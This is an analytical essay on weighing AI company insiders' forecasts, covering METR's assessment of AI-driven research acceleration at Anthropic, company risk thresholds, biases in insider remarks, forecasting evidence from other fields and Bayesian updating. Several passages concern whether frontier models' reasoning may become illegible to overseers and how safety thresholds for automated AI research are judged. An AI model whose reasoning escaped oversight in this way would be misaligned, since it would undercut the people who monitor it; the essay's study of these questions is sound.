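The September 2026 deadline for OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern has passed, and it is unclear whether the company met it. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. If his assessment is right, OpenAI had arguably reached its goal two months early.

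*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a harder test that AI agents failed in the same year. They tried to write two papers that the researchers behind the original work would accept, and the researchers rejected both.

This doesn't refute Brown, since many human interns would also fail to write an acceptable paper on their own. He was comparing usefulness on "most tasks", and a model that answers immediately can be more useful than a student who needs supervision, even if the student is the better scientist.

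Nobody defined in advance what an intern had to be able to do, so OpenAI and a sceptic could both be right when one cites the tasks on which the model beats a student and the other cites the rejected papers.

### Staff surveys in safety decisions

Anthropic also collects its employees' judgements more formally and uses them as evidence that its models are safe. If a model could do the work of the company's own researchers, AI progress might outpace safety measures. Automated tests once helped to rule out that models had this ability. But according to the forum poster wunan, the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (a report on the model's tests and risks) described all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to show how much they were improving.

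In 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview, and one called the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If the 18 were a random sample of the company's researchers, the true share who held that view could be anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. Even a unanimous "no" from 18 people would be weak reassurance. If a tenth of all the company's researchers thought a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 18 would include none of them 15% of the time (0.9^18).

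Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used an earlier survey, about Opus 4.6, to help argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

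METR also objected, more fundamentally, that a question about replacing a researcher covers a whole job. Everyone surveyed could correctly answer "no" even if a model could do nine-tenths of that job and research had become much faster. Anthropic's July 2026 policy addresses this with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the threshold's two conditions: AI capabilities must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own contribution must be a plausible cause.

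Applying the new threshold still required a great deal of judgement. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

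METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its public wording in August matched the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. Readers would have planned differently if they had seen "probably just under two, possibly over".

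### Staff impressions and METR's assessment

Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them have risen steeply. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3, which suggests that a few very high answers pulled up the mean. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview. By the autumn, staff using unreleased models were informally reporting figures of around 12 times.

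Anthropic doubts some of these numbers. It thought the true figure in March was a bit below 4. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the volume of code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line was worth as much as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for clearer definitions and suggested that an outside party run the surveys.

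METR then assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

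Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2x on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica notes that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains how a twofold speed-up of the company and a twelvefold speed-up of its researchers can both be true. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't grown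 any faster, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which rises to perhaps 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

That is close to what staff reported, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation magnifies any error in the starting estimate. Under the same assumptions, and before allowing for harder discoveries, METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 implies that researchers are about 1.4 times as productive, and its highest, 2.9, implies about 23 times. Almost any figure between 1.4 and 23 would therefore have matched some estimate in METR's range.

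Insiders still judged the overall pace better than most outsiders did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just below two, was much closer to what METR later found. The two figures aren't independent, since METR worked from Anthropic's data, but staff could still see the size of a safety-relevant speed-up that well-informed outsiders underestimated.

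The forum post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed a very similar change, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If AI assistance had instead doubled the pace again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. A study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also linked the industry's earlier acceleration to reasoning models.

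This is a good objection to crediting AI with the change in late 2025, and METR partly concedes it by saying that other causes mattered then. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI sustains the pace now, so outsiders can't weigh them. But the two explanations make different predictions. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new rate, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits METR's chart in a third way, with a one-off jump when Mythos arrived and a smaller lasting speed-up of about 1.6 times.

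### What insiders know, and for how long

What Anthropic showed METR gives a fair picture of what insiders can know. It included scores for unreleased models, measurements from each stage of training, the computing power spent on each area, analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic evidently makes numerical forecasts about its models for its own use, while the public has to rely on interviews.

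Some of this information changes what one can conclude about Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. One could still argue for that from the released models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, though this increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

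Private knowledge of a particular model soon becomes less useful, because anyone can test the model once it is released. On METR's chart, dprkay found early versions of two models 1.6 to 1.7 points below what appear to be the finished ones, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress at the current rate. Estimates of how much progress has sped up went out of date almost as quickly. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, and about six weeks later METR estimated it at two times. If the pace of progress has doubled, a remark that would once have been out of date in six months is now out of date in three.

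Staff who know a company's training plans can forecast further ahead. Those who knew of Astra's design before its release, for example, could have foreseen something that no trend showed. But a plan is only useful while the company keeps to it. Knowledge of failed training runs probably stays useful longest. Companies seldom publish these failures, so outsiders may go on expecting a method to work for months after staff have watched it fail. An insider who says that something won't happen soon may know of such a failure, but these forecasts attract much less attention than predictions of a breakthrough.

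Insiders also know only their own company well. Hassabis could judge how close his own mathematicians were to a proof, but he probably knew much less about the work at OpenAI that later produced one.

### Pressures on what insiders say

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. This gives them a reason to expect powerful models soon and to expect those models to be controllable, since both raise the company's value. There is little evidence that this changes their forecasts. Company heads predicted human-level AI earlier than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is consistent with such a bias, but they also had more information. The panel's industry members did not tend to predict earlier dates, though few of them worked at leading companies. Comparing the forecasts of staff with and without shares would provide better evidence, but no such comparison seems to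 exist.

Recruitment also encourages bold forecasts, because ambitious researchers want to work where the breakthroughs will happen. Brown made his remark about interns at a conference in Seoul, where young researchers were queuing at OpenAI's stand to meet its recruiters. The remark was good publicity for OpenAI, though an odd way to promote internships. The setting doesn't show that recruitment changed what Brown believed, and he may simply have been answering the question.

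Regulation can bias a company's forecasts in either direction, depending on what the company wants from the government. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 appeared in its recommendations for the US government's AI plan, where an early date makes every recommendation more urgent. When crossing a threshold would bring new duties or scrutiny, a company has the opposite incentive and benefits from reporting that it is still just below the threshold. Either this incentive or ordinary editing for brevity would produce the gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report.

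Confidentiality mostly makes insiders vague. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, on safety grounds as well as commercial ones, but readers can't check the conclusion, even though it comes from an outside evaluator. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. An employee who speaks to a reporter usually can't do even that, so listeners can't tell whether a vague remark rests on strong private evidence or on none.

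Colleagues also reinforce one another's biases, whether toward low or high estimates. METR's staff, who had given the lowest estimates in METR's survey of technical workers, were surprised some months later by how much Anthropic had sped up. The result of METR's early-2025 trial may have made them slow to notice a change. Anthropic's staff seem to be biased toward high estimates. Cherny had written no code by hand for two months when he put the company's share of AI-written code at "pretty much 100%", but its leaders later said only "more than 90 percent". He may have assumed that his own habits, and those of the people around him, were typical.

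Journalists then choose which remarks the public hears, and they tend to make forecasts bolder. Amodei said that we "may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code. Fortune's article quoted him correctly, but its photo caption reported him as saying that AI *will* be writing all code by that time next year. Similarly, the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. People who check forecasts are also selective. Daring Fireball's writer 
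had put Amodei's forecast on a calendar a year ahead because it seemed likely to be funny, and then found it less wrong than expected. Dull forecasts that come true tend to go unreported and unchecked, which distorts any record built from press coverage.

### Warnings against a company's interest

A company's warning that its own model is dangerous or hard to control often deserves extra credit, because the admission hurts the company. But warnings can also serve a company's interests. Saying that a model may soon transform the world implies that it is very capable, which interests investors. Warnings can also build support for rules that are too expensive for small companies but not for large ones, and attract staff who care about safety. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Slowing down alone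 would hurt Anthropic a great deal, but an industry-wide slowdown would hurt it much less and might preserve its position.

The statement in Anthropic's S-1 is similarly mixed evidence. Telling investors that the company may be about to cross its own danger threshold is unlikely to help sell shares. But securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose such risks before a sale, since investors can sue over omissions, so the statement is less of an admission than it first appears. It is still probably better evidence than a remark on a podcast, because the same law makes it risky to invent claims.

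A forecast is more informative if the speaker would have said something different had they believed the opposite. A company that thought its models were years from speeding up research would have had no reason to tell investors that the threshold was imminent, so the filing is informative. An executive who warns in every interview that AI is moving dangerously fast would probably have said the same this month whatever the latest results showed. In the insiders' defence, Mowshowitz argues that people with private information had been warning loudly for some time that progress was fast, and that outsiders who were shocked by METR's findings had discounted those warnings too heavily.

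### Forecasts as statements of intention

A chief executive who predicts what the company's product will do is partly announcing what the company will try to make it do. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code, and Amodei made his forecast the next month. The forecast was most accurate at Anthropic, where he could give every engineer the tool, pay for as much computing power as they wanted, and have his researchers fix any problems they had with it. He had no such power over programmers at a bank, for example.

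Amodei's forecast is strong evidence that Anthropic would push hard for AI-written code, but much weaker evidence about when it would succeed. Suppose he was 95% sure that Anthropic would push hard and thought a hard push had a 60% chance of bringing the share of AI-written code to 90% within six months. If the share could reach 90% only through such a push, his forecast should have been 57%. His inside knowledge mostly concerns whether Anthropic would push, which was already close to certain. Whether the push would succeed in time depended on how well the technology worked and how quickly people changed their habits, and there he had a smaller advantage and a stronger motive to be optimistic.

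Publishing a goal also affects whether it comes true. Once OpenAI had announced an AI research intern for September 2026, its staff had a date to work towards, and its managers had a reason to favour projects that would help meet it. As September approached, the managers also had a reason to accept an easier definition of what an intern does. There is no sign that Brown deliberately lowered the standard. But the people who set the target were also best placed to say whether they had hit it, which is a good reason to write down the test in advance and have someone else apply it.

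When insiders predict that something will go wrong with their company's models, the company may act to prevent it. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. An employee who had predicted illegible reasoning from an early version of the design could have been right about the technology but wrong about the outcome, perhaps because managers took the prediction seriously. Insiders rarely specify whether they are predicting what will happen if nobody intervenes or have already allowed for the company's response, and someone planning safety research around such a forecast needs to know which.

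## How insiders and experts forecast in other fields

AI companies have made too few dated forecasts to show how much inside knowledge usually helps. In other fields, researchers have compared insiders with outsiders over hundreds of outcomes, and a few of these comparisons come close to isolating how much private information helps.

### Analysts with classified information

The most famous comparison comes from the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the winning team, forecast world events from public sources, while intelligence analysts with access to classified material traded on many of the same questions in a separate prediction market. In November 2013, David Ignatius of the Washington Post wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst "who could read intercepts".

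Seth Goldstein, who managed the research programme for the government, and colleagues later compared the volunteers with the analysts on 139 questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market. For example, if the analysts had scored 0.20, the volunteers would have scored about 0.13, where lower scores are better.

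Much of this gap probably came from how the organisers combined the forecasts. They averaged the volunteers' probabilities, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. For the analysts, they used a market price, which is less reliable when few people trade. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, reports that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The volunteers' plain average did notably worse than the analysts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), a later article by Arb's founders, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

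The comparison had other weaknesses. The volunteers' forecast combined predictions from superforecasters with those from thousands of ordinary participants. A commenter on the Arb review also pointed out that analysts may have traded outside their own subjects, so an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Still, if classified material had settled most of the questions, the analysts should have won clearly by any method. Either the material added little or the analysts used it badly. The same commenter cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. Someone who hears that a forecast comes from inside OpenAI could easily make the same mistake.

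Secret information matters more when the outcome depends on a decision that a few people are already acting on. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable", and later as "very high". Metaculus users didn't put the risk above 50% until mid-February, according to IFP. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv began, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. This is one famous case, but OpenAI staff had the same kind of advantage when they knew about Astra's design early.

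Readers of intelligence reports can also go wrong when they turn an insider's words into a probability. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with written reports, which often express likelihood in words. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports gave their own forecasts, then read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. By these estimates, the market was significantly more accurate than the reports.

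Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the result depended heavily on the readers, five analysts whose average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Their scores when interpreting the reports had a 0.98 correlation with the scores of their personal forecasts, so they may have been putting their own views into the reports. Anyone who interprets "give it about a year" as 70% is doing the same task with much less text to go on.

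### Managers and stock-market analysts

Company managers are a closer match for AI executives than intelligence analysts are, because they influence the results they forecast. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' forecasts of their companies' annual earnings per share with forecasts by outside analysts. The analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with macroeconomic factors such as GDP or energy costs. The managers were more accurate when earnings depended on management decisions that outsiders found hard to anticipate, such as how to deal with unusually large inventories, spare capacity or a loss.

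CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) argues that managers' advantage in forecasting earnings grows in a downturn, when conditions change quickly and managers get timely news from their own operations. The study it describes measures how informative a forecast is partly by how far share prices move when managers disagree with analysts. Those price moves reflect whether investors believe managers, which isn't quite the same as whether managers are right.

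Good data about one's own business doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked 6,594 US businesses to predict the revenue they would receive through a payments company in the next quarter. The businesses had six employees on average, and the respondent was nearly always the founder or chief executive. They could look up their past revenue at any time and earned a bonus if their forecast came within 10% of the actual figure. Only 18% of the forecasts came that close, and on average the forecasts were 16% too optimistic.

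The owners were also overconfident. The probabilities they gave implied about half the variance that Bloom and colleagues measured. If their errors followed a bell curve, a range that an owner thought 90% likely to contain the result would have contained it only about 75% of the time.

Raising the bonus to $400 removed about three-quarters of the owners' average optimism, so they could evidently control some of it, but the effect disappeared by the next survey. The larger bonus barely improved their accuracy, because much of the error varied from one owner to another. Similarly, a reader could correct for the average optimism of AI staff and still be far off about a particular insider.

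### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies can also find out what their employees know by letting them bet. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studies markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes basic materials. Google let all its employees trade on whether the company would meet quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford invited staff from relevant departments to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines. Koch picked 58 employees, 57 of whom took part, and most of its markets were on outside events such as changes in commodity prices.

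The markets did well even though the prizes were small. Ford already employed experts to forecast sales, and its market's mean squared error was 25% lower than theirs. The sample covered only 13 weeks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the market and the experts were equally accurate. At Google and Koch, the markets were more accurate than the in-house experts who had helped write the questions.

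Google's traders were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on schedule. They showed no clear optimism about product quality or demand. Koch's traders, who were betting on events they couldn't influence, showed almost no bias. So Google's employees were most optimistic about the outcomes they had the most control over and should have known the most about.

People who worked on a project, together with their friends, made about 10% of the trades on it and tended to bet on its success, but did not reliably profit. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and more successful. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these engineers had relevant knowledge but fewer professional reasons to be biased. New employees, mostly straight from university, were especially optimistic, perhaps because they mistook the company's goals for forecasts. Experienced traders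 bet against these biases, which had essentially disappeared by the end of the period.

Mood also affected prices. When Google's shares rose by 2% in a day, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. Moods and opinions also seem to spread between coworkers. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. Several researchers on one team at an AI company may therefore be repeating a single opinion.

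At least one of Google's forecasts seems to have helped prevent the outcome it predicted. For six quarters the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. Apparently in response, a senior manager joked to staff about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company", then announced changes to the plan. Google made the hire that quarter. Employees at an AI company who predict that its models' reasoning will become unreadable could likewise be wrong because the company acts on their forecast.

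Employees can now bet on public markets too. In *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade*, Bandy, Fox and colleagues (2026) warn companies that such trades can leak secrets, including the timing of a product launch, and that insiders might manipulate events to win. The price of a bet on when an AI company will release its next model may reflect information that no employee would give a reporter, though outsiders can't tell how much.

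### The planning fallacy

The optimism about deadlines at Google is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects have usually run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979.

Medical research provides an unusually clear measurement of insiders' forecasts. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of newly registered trials for three probabilities: that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit, that the trial would recruit all its planned patients, and that it would close on time. Of those asked, 740 responded. The last column of the table shows discrimination, which is the chance that a trial in which the event happened had received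 a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Closing on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators knew something about which treatments would work, but they were so optimistic that their forecasts scored no better than always predicting 50%. They knew almost nothing about which trials would meet their deadlines. Across the registry, 27% of similar trials closed on time, and predicting 27% for every trial would have scored 0.14. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because only 17% of the invited investigators replied and a trial that closed a day late counted as a failure.

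Software projects also overrun, though by less. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that average overruns in most surveys were 30–40%. Jørgensen's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) gives an average overrun of about 30% and notes that estimates had hardly improved since the 1980s.

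Some of this underestimation comes from selection rather than bad judgement. Jørgensen writes on InfoQ that underestimates are common when companies compete on price, while in-house projects show no such tendency and sometimes tend towards overestimates. Suppose three companies estimate that a job will take 80, 100 and 120 days, and it takes 100. Their estimates are right on average, but a client who picks the lowest will see an overrun of 25%. A journalist who quotes the boldest of three AI researchers creates the same kind of error.

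Developers' ranges are also too narrow. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken cite programmers whose 98% ranges contained the actual effort only 60% of the time. One reason is that developers tend to ignore the requested confidence level, as Jørgensen found in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*.

Practice with feedback improves calibration, but slowly. When software professionals estimated 30 tasks and learned the result after each one, their 90% ranges contained the actual effort 64% of the time in the first ten tasks, 70% in the next ten and 81% in the last ten. Their employers may not want wider ranges. In an experiment recounted in the blog post *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers*, 37 Norwegian software professionals imagined managing two developers and tended to prefer the overconfident one.

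### Why a field can move fast while its projects run late

The planning fallacy seems to conflict with the record of AI forecasts, in which experts mostly underestimated progress. Energy researchers have made the same error. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Simple models that extended past trends did better overall than experts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology.

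Wiser and colleagues (2021) found the same for wind power in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*. Costs had fallen much faster than experts predicted in 2015, and by 2020 the experts expected 2050 costs to be about half what the 2015 survey had suggested.

A field can beat expectations even when its projects run late, because only one team needs to succeed. Suppose ten teams each say they have a 40% chance of solving a problem this year, and the true chance is only 20%. Every team is badly overconfident, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Hassabis's missed forecast about a Millennium Prize problem fits this pattern, since another company soon solved it.

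Experts sometimes overestimate technology, though, as they did in the 2022 tournament's questions about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Perhaps they tend to underestimate technologies that many companies already make at scale and overestimate those with few working plants. If so, AI benchmark scores would resemble wind power, while latent reasoning in a frontier model, as of 2025, was more like air capture.

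### When experience makes an expert accurate

Political experts have one of the worst forecasting records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from many of them from 1987 to 2003. As Kokotajlo recounts, a good number did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple algorithms. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worst, while those who drew on many sources and doubted their ability to forecast did better.

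Arb's review found surprisingly few studies that compared good generalists with experts, even though readers have often concluded that the generalists do better at everything. In the fairest study, which covered 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters did only about 3% better than experts, and people who were both did best. Warren Hatch, also of Good Judgment, objected that most of the reviewed studies didn't include superforecasters. Arb's researchers thought machine learning might be a field where expertise helps, though they were only 40% confident of this.

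Even if the best experts forecast better than the best generalists, a reader may not be able to tell which experts are best. IFP points out that forecasters have public scores, whereas experts often get their reputations from publications and job titles. In practice, the reader may be choosing between a top forecaster and an average expert.

Kahneman spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions often work, such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the same signs to predict the same results, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

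Cancer doctors see many patients with similar diseases and find out within months or a few years how long each one lived. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists predicted the survival of 102 patients with incurable cancer. Half the patients lived at least as long as the doctor's central estimate, and 10% died sooner than the doctor had predicted the worst-off tenth of similar patients would. The predictions were well calibrated, though they could be far off for an individual patient.

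Results of new treatments are less regular and take years to arrive. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 experts about 25 cancer trials. The experts' Brier score was about 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Some had first practised on five finished trials and seen the answers, but this made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising after so little practice.

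Some work at AI companies probably meets both conditions. An engineer who watches training runs every day may learn within hours whether a change has made a run unstable. That engineer's hunch that a run is about to fail is worth taking seriously, even without an explanation.

Predicting how the next frontier model will reason is different because a company trains only a few such models a year and changes several things each time. Its staff therefore see few cases and can't easily tell which change had which effect. OpenAI's changing results on reinforcement learning and models' control over their reasoning also suggest that the patterns may not last.

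Feedback also teaches little unless someone has recorded the prediction. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that even US intelligence agencies, whose job includes forecasting, did not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Anthropic's internal forecasts of its future models' performance could give its staff this kind of feedback if the company scores them and tells the forecasters the results.

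### What carries over to AI labs

Hutton and colleagues' finding about managers is the most likely to apply to AI companies, because their staff also know about decisions that outsiders can't easily infer. Like the managers, AI company staff lose this advantage on questions about the whole field, where an outsider who follows every company may do better.

AI researchers probably also give ranges that are too narrow. Shop owners forecasting sales and programmers estimating tasks have made this mistake, and 20 rounds of feedback did not fully eliminate it. AI researchers have no obvious protection against it, and they get less practice.

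The planning fallacy applies only to things that a company is trying to finish. If latent reasoning requires a new design, somebody has to build it, and the date will probably slip. But no company sets out to make its models' text unreadable, so if the text drifts as a side effect of training, the planning fallacy gives no reason to expect a delay. The OpenAI researcher who gave legibility "about a year" didn't specify a cause. Adding the usual 30% overrun would move the predicted date to about October 2026, a month after Astra came out, but the near match is a coincidence unless the researcher was thinking of a planned design.

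The delays in these fields are a better guide to the direction of errors in AI forecasts than to their size. Clinical trials have to wait for patients, and the software surveys describe human programmers, whereas AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. The intelligence analysts' poor results may also understate what AI staff know, because analysts watch foreign governments from a distance, while AI researchers build the systems they make forecasts about and can run experiments on them.

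Other differences make AI insiders' remarks less reliable than these records suggest. A company's published accounts show within about a year whether an earnings forecast was right, and Google's traders could win prizes for accuracy. An insider who makes a casual remark to a journalist loses nothing if it is wrong, particularly if the insider is anonymous. If the researcher with the half-built program could choose whom to ask at OpenAI, the Google results suggest that an experienced engineer who knows the company well but doesn't work on that model would be the better choice.

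## How to weigh and combine insider predictions

The researcher with the half-built program can rarely choose whom to ask. She has to combine one anonymous remark with what she believed before she read it. She can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. She will have to guess some numbers that nobody has measured, so the answer will be rough, but working through the calculation will show her which guesses matter most.

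### One remark as evidence

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To update, she multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose she started with a 20% chance that models' reasoning would become unreadable within a year. Suppose an insider would have a 60% chance of predicting this if it was going to happen and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. The remark more than doubles her probability, but she should still think the reasoning will probably stay readable.

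These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Probability before the remark | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Two readers who fully agree on how informative the insider is can still end up at 14% and 75% if one started at 5% and the other at 50%. Many arguments about whether to trust insiders are probably about these starting probabilities.

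The likelihood ratio is also different from the share of changes the insider predicts. A cautious engineer might predict a change with probability 0.3 if it was coming and 0.02 if it wasn't. The engineer would miss most changes, but the ratio is 15, so a warning should raise the researcher's probability from 20% to 79%. An executive might predict the same change with probability 0.6 if it was coming and 0.5 if it wasn't. The executive would miss fewer changes, but the ratio is only 1.2, so the same warning should raise the researcher's probability only to 23%.

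Her starting probability must not already include the evidence she is about to add. If she arrived at 20% partly by reading other insiders' warnings, and this insider is worried for the same reasons, she has already counted some of the evidence the remark could provide.

### The remarks that reach print

The 43% figure applies when a reporter asked one insider and printed the answer. Suppose the reporter instead asked five, who answered independently, and printed only the most alarming answer. If the change is coming, the chance that at least one of the five predicts it is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%. If it isn't coming, the chance is still 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and the researcher's probability rises only to about 27%. With 20 insiders, an alarming quote would be almost certain either way, and her probability should stay at about 20%.

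She would learn far more from the count, because the reporter could have printed the same quote whether one, two or three of the five insiders had predicted the change. Under the same assumptions, an insider's failure to predict the change is evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If she knew that exactly one of the five had predicted it, her probability should fall below 5%. If two had, it should be 22%, and if three had, 63%.

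The Information called its source "pessimistic", which suggests that the reporter had also heard from people who were less worried. With these numbers, a reader who assumed the source was the only person asked would arrive at an estimate 16 percentage points too high.

The correction is smaller if the insiders tend to agree with one another. If all five would always give the same answer, asking five is the same as asking one, and 43% needs no correction.

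### What "about a year" means

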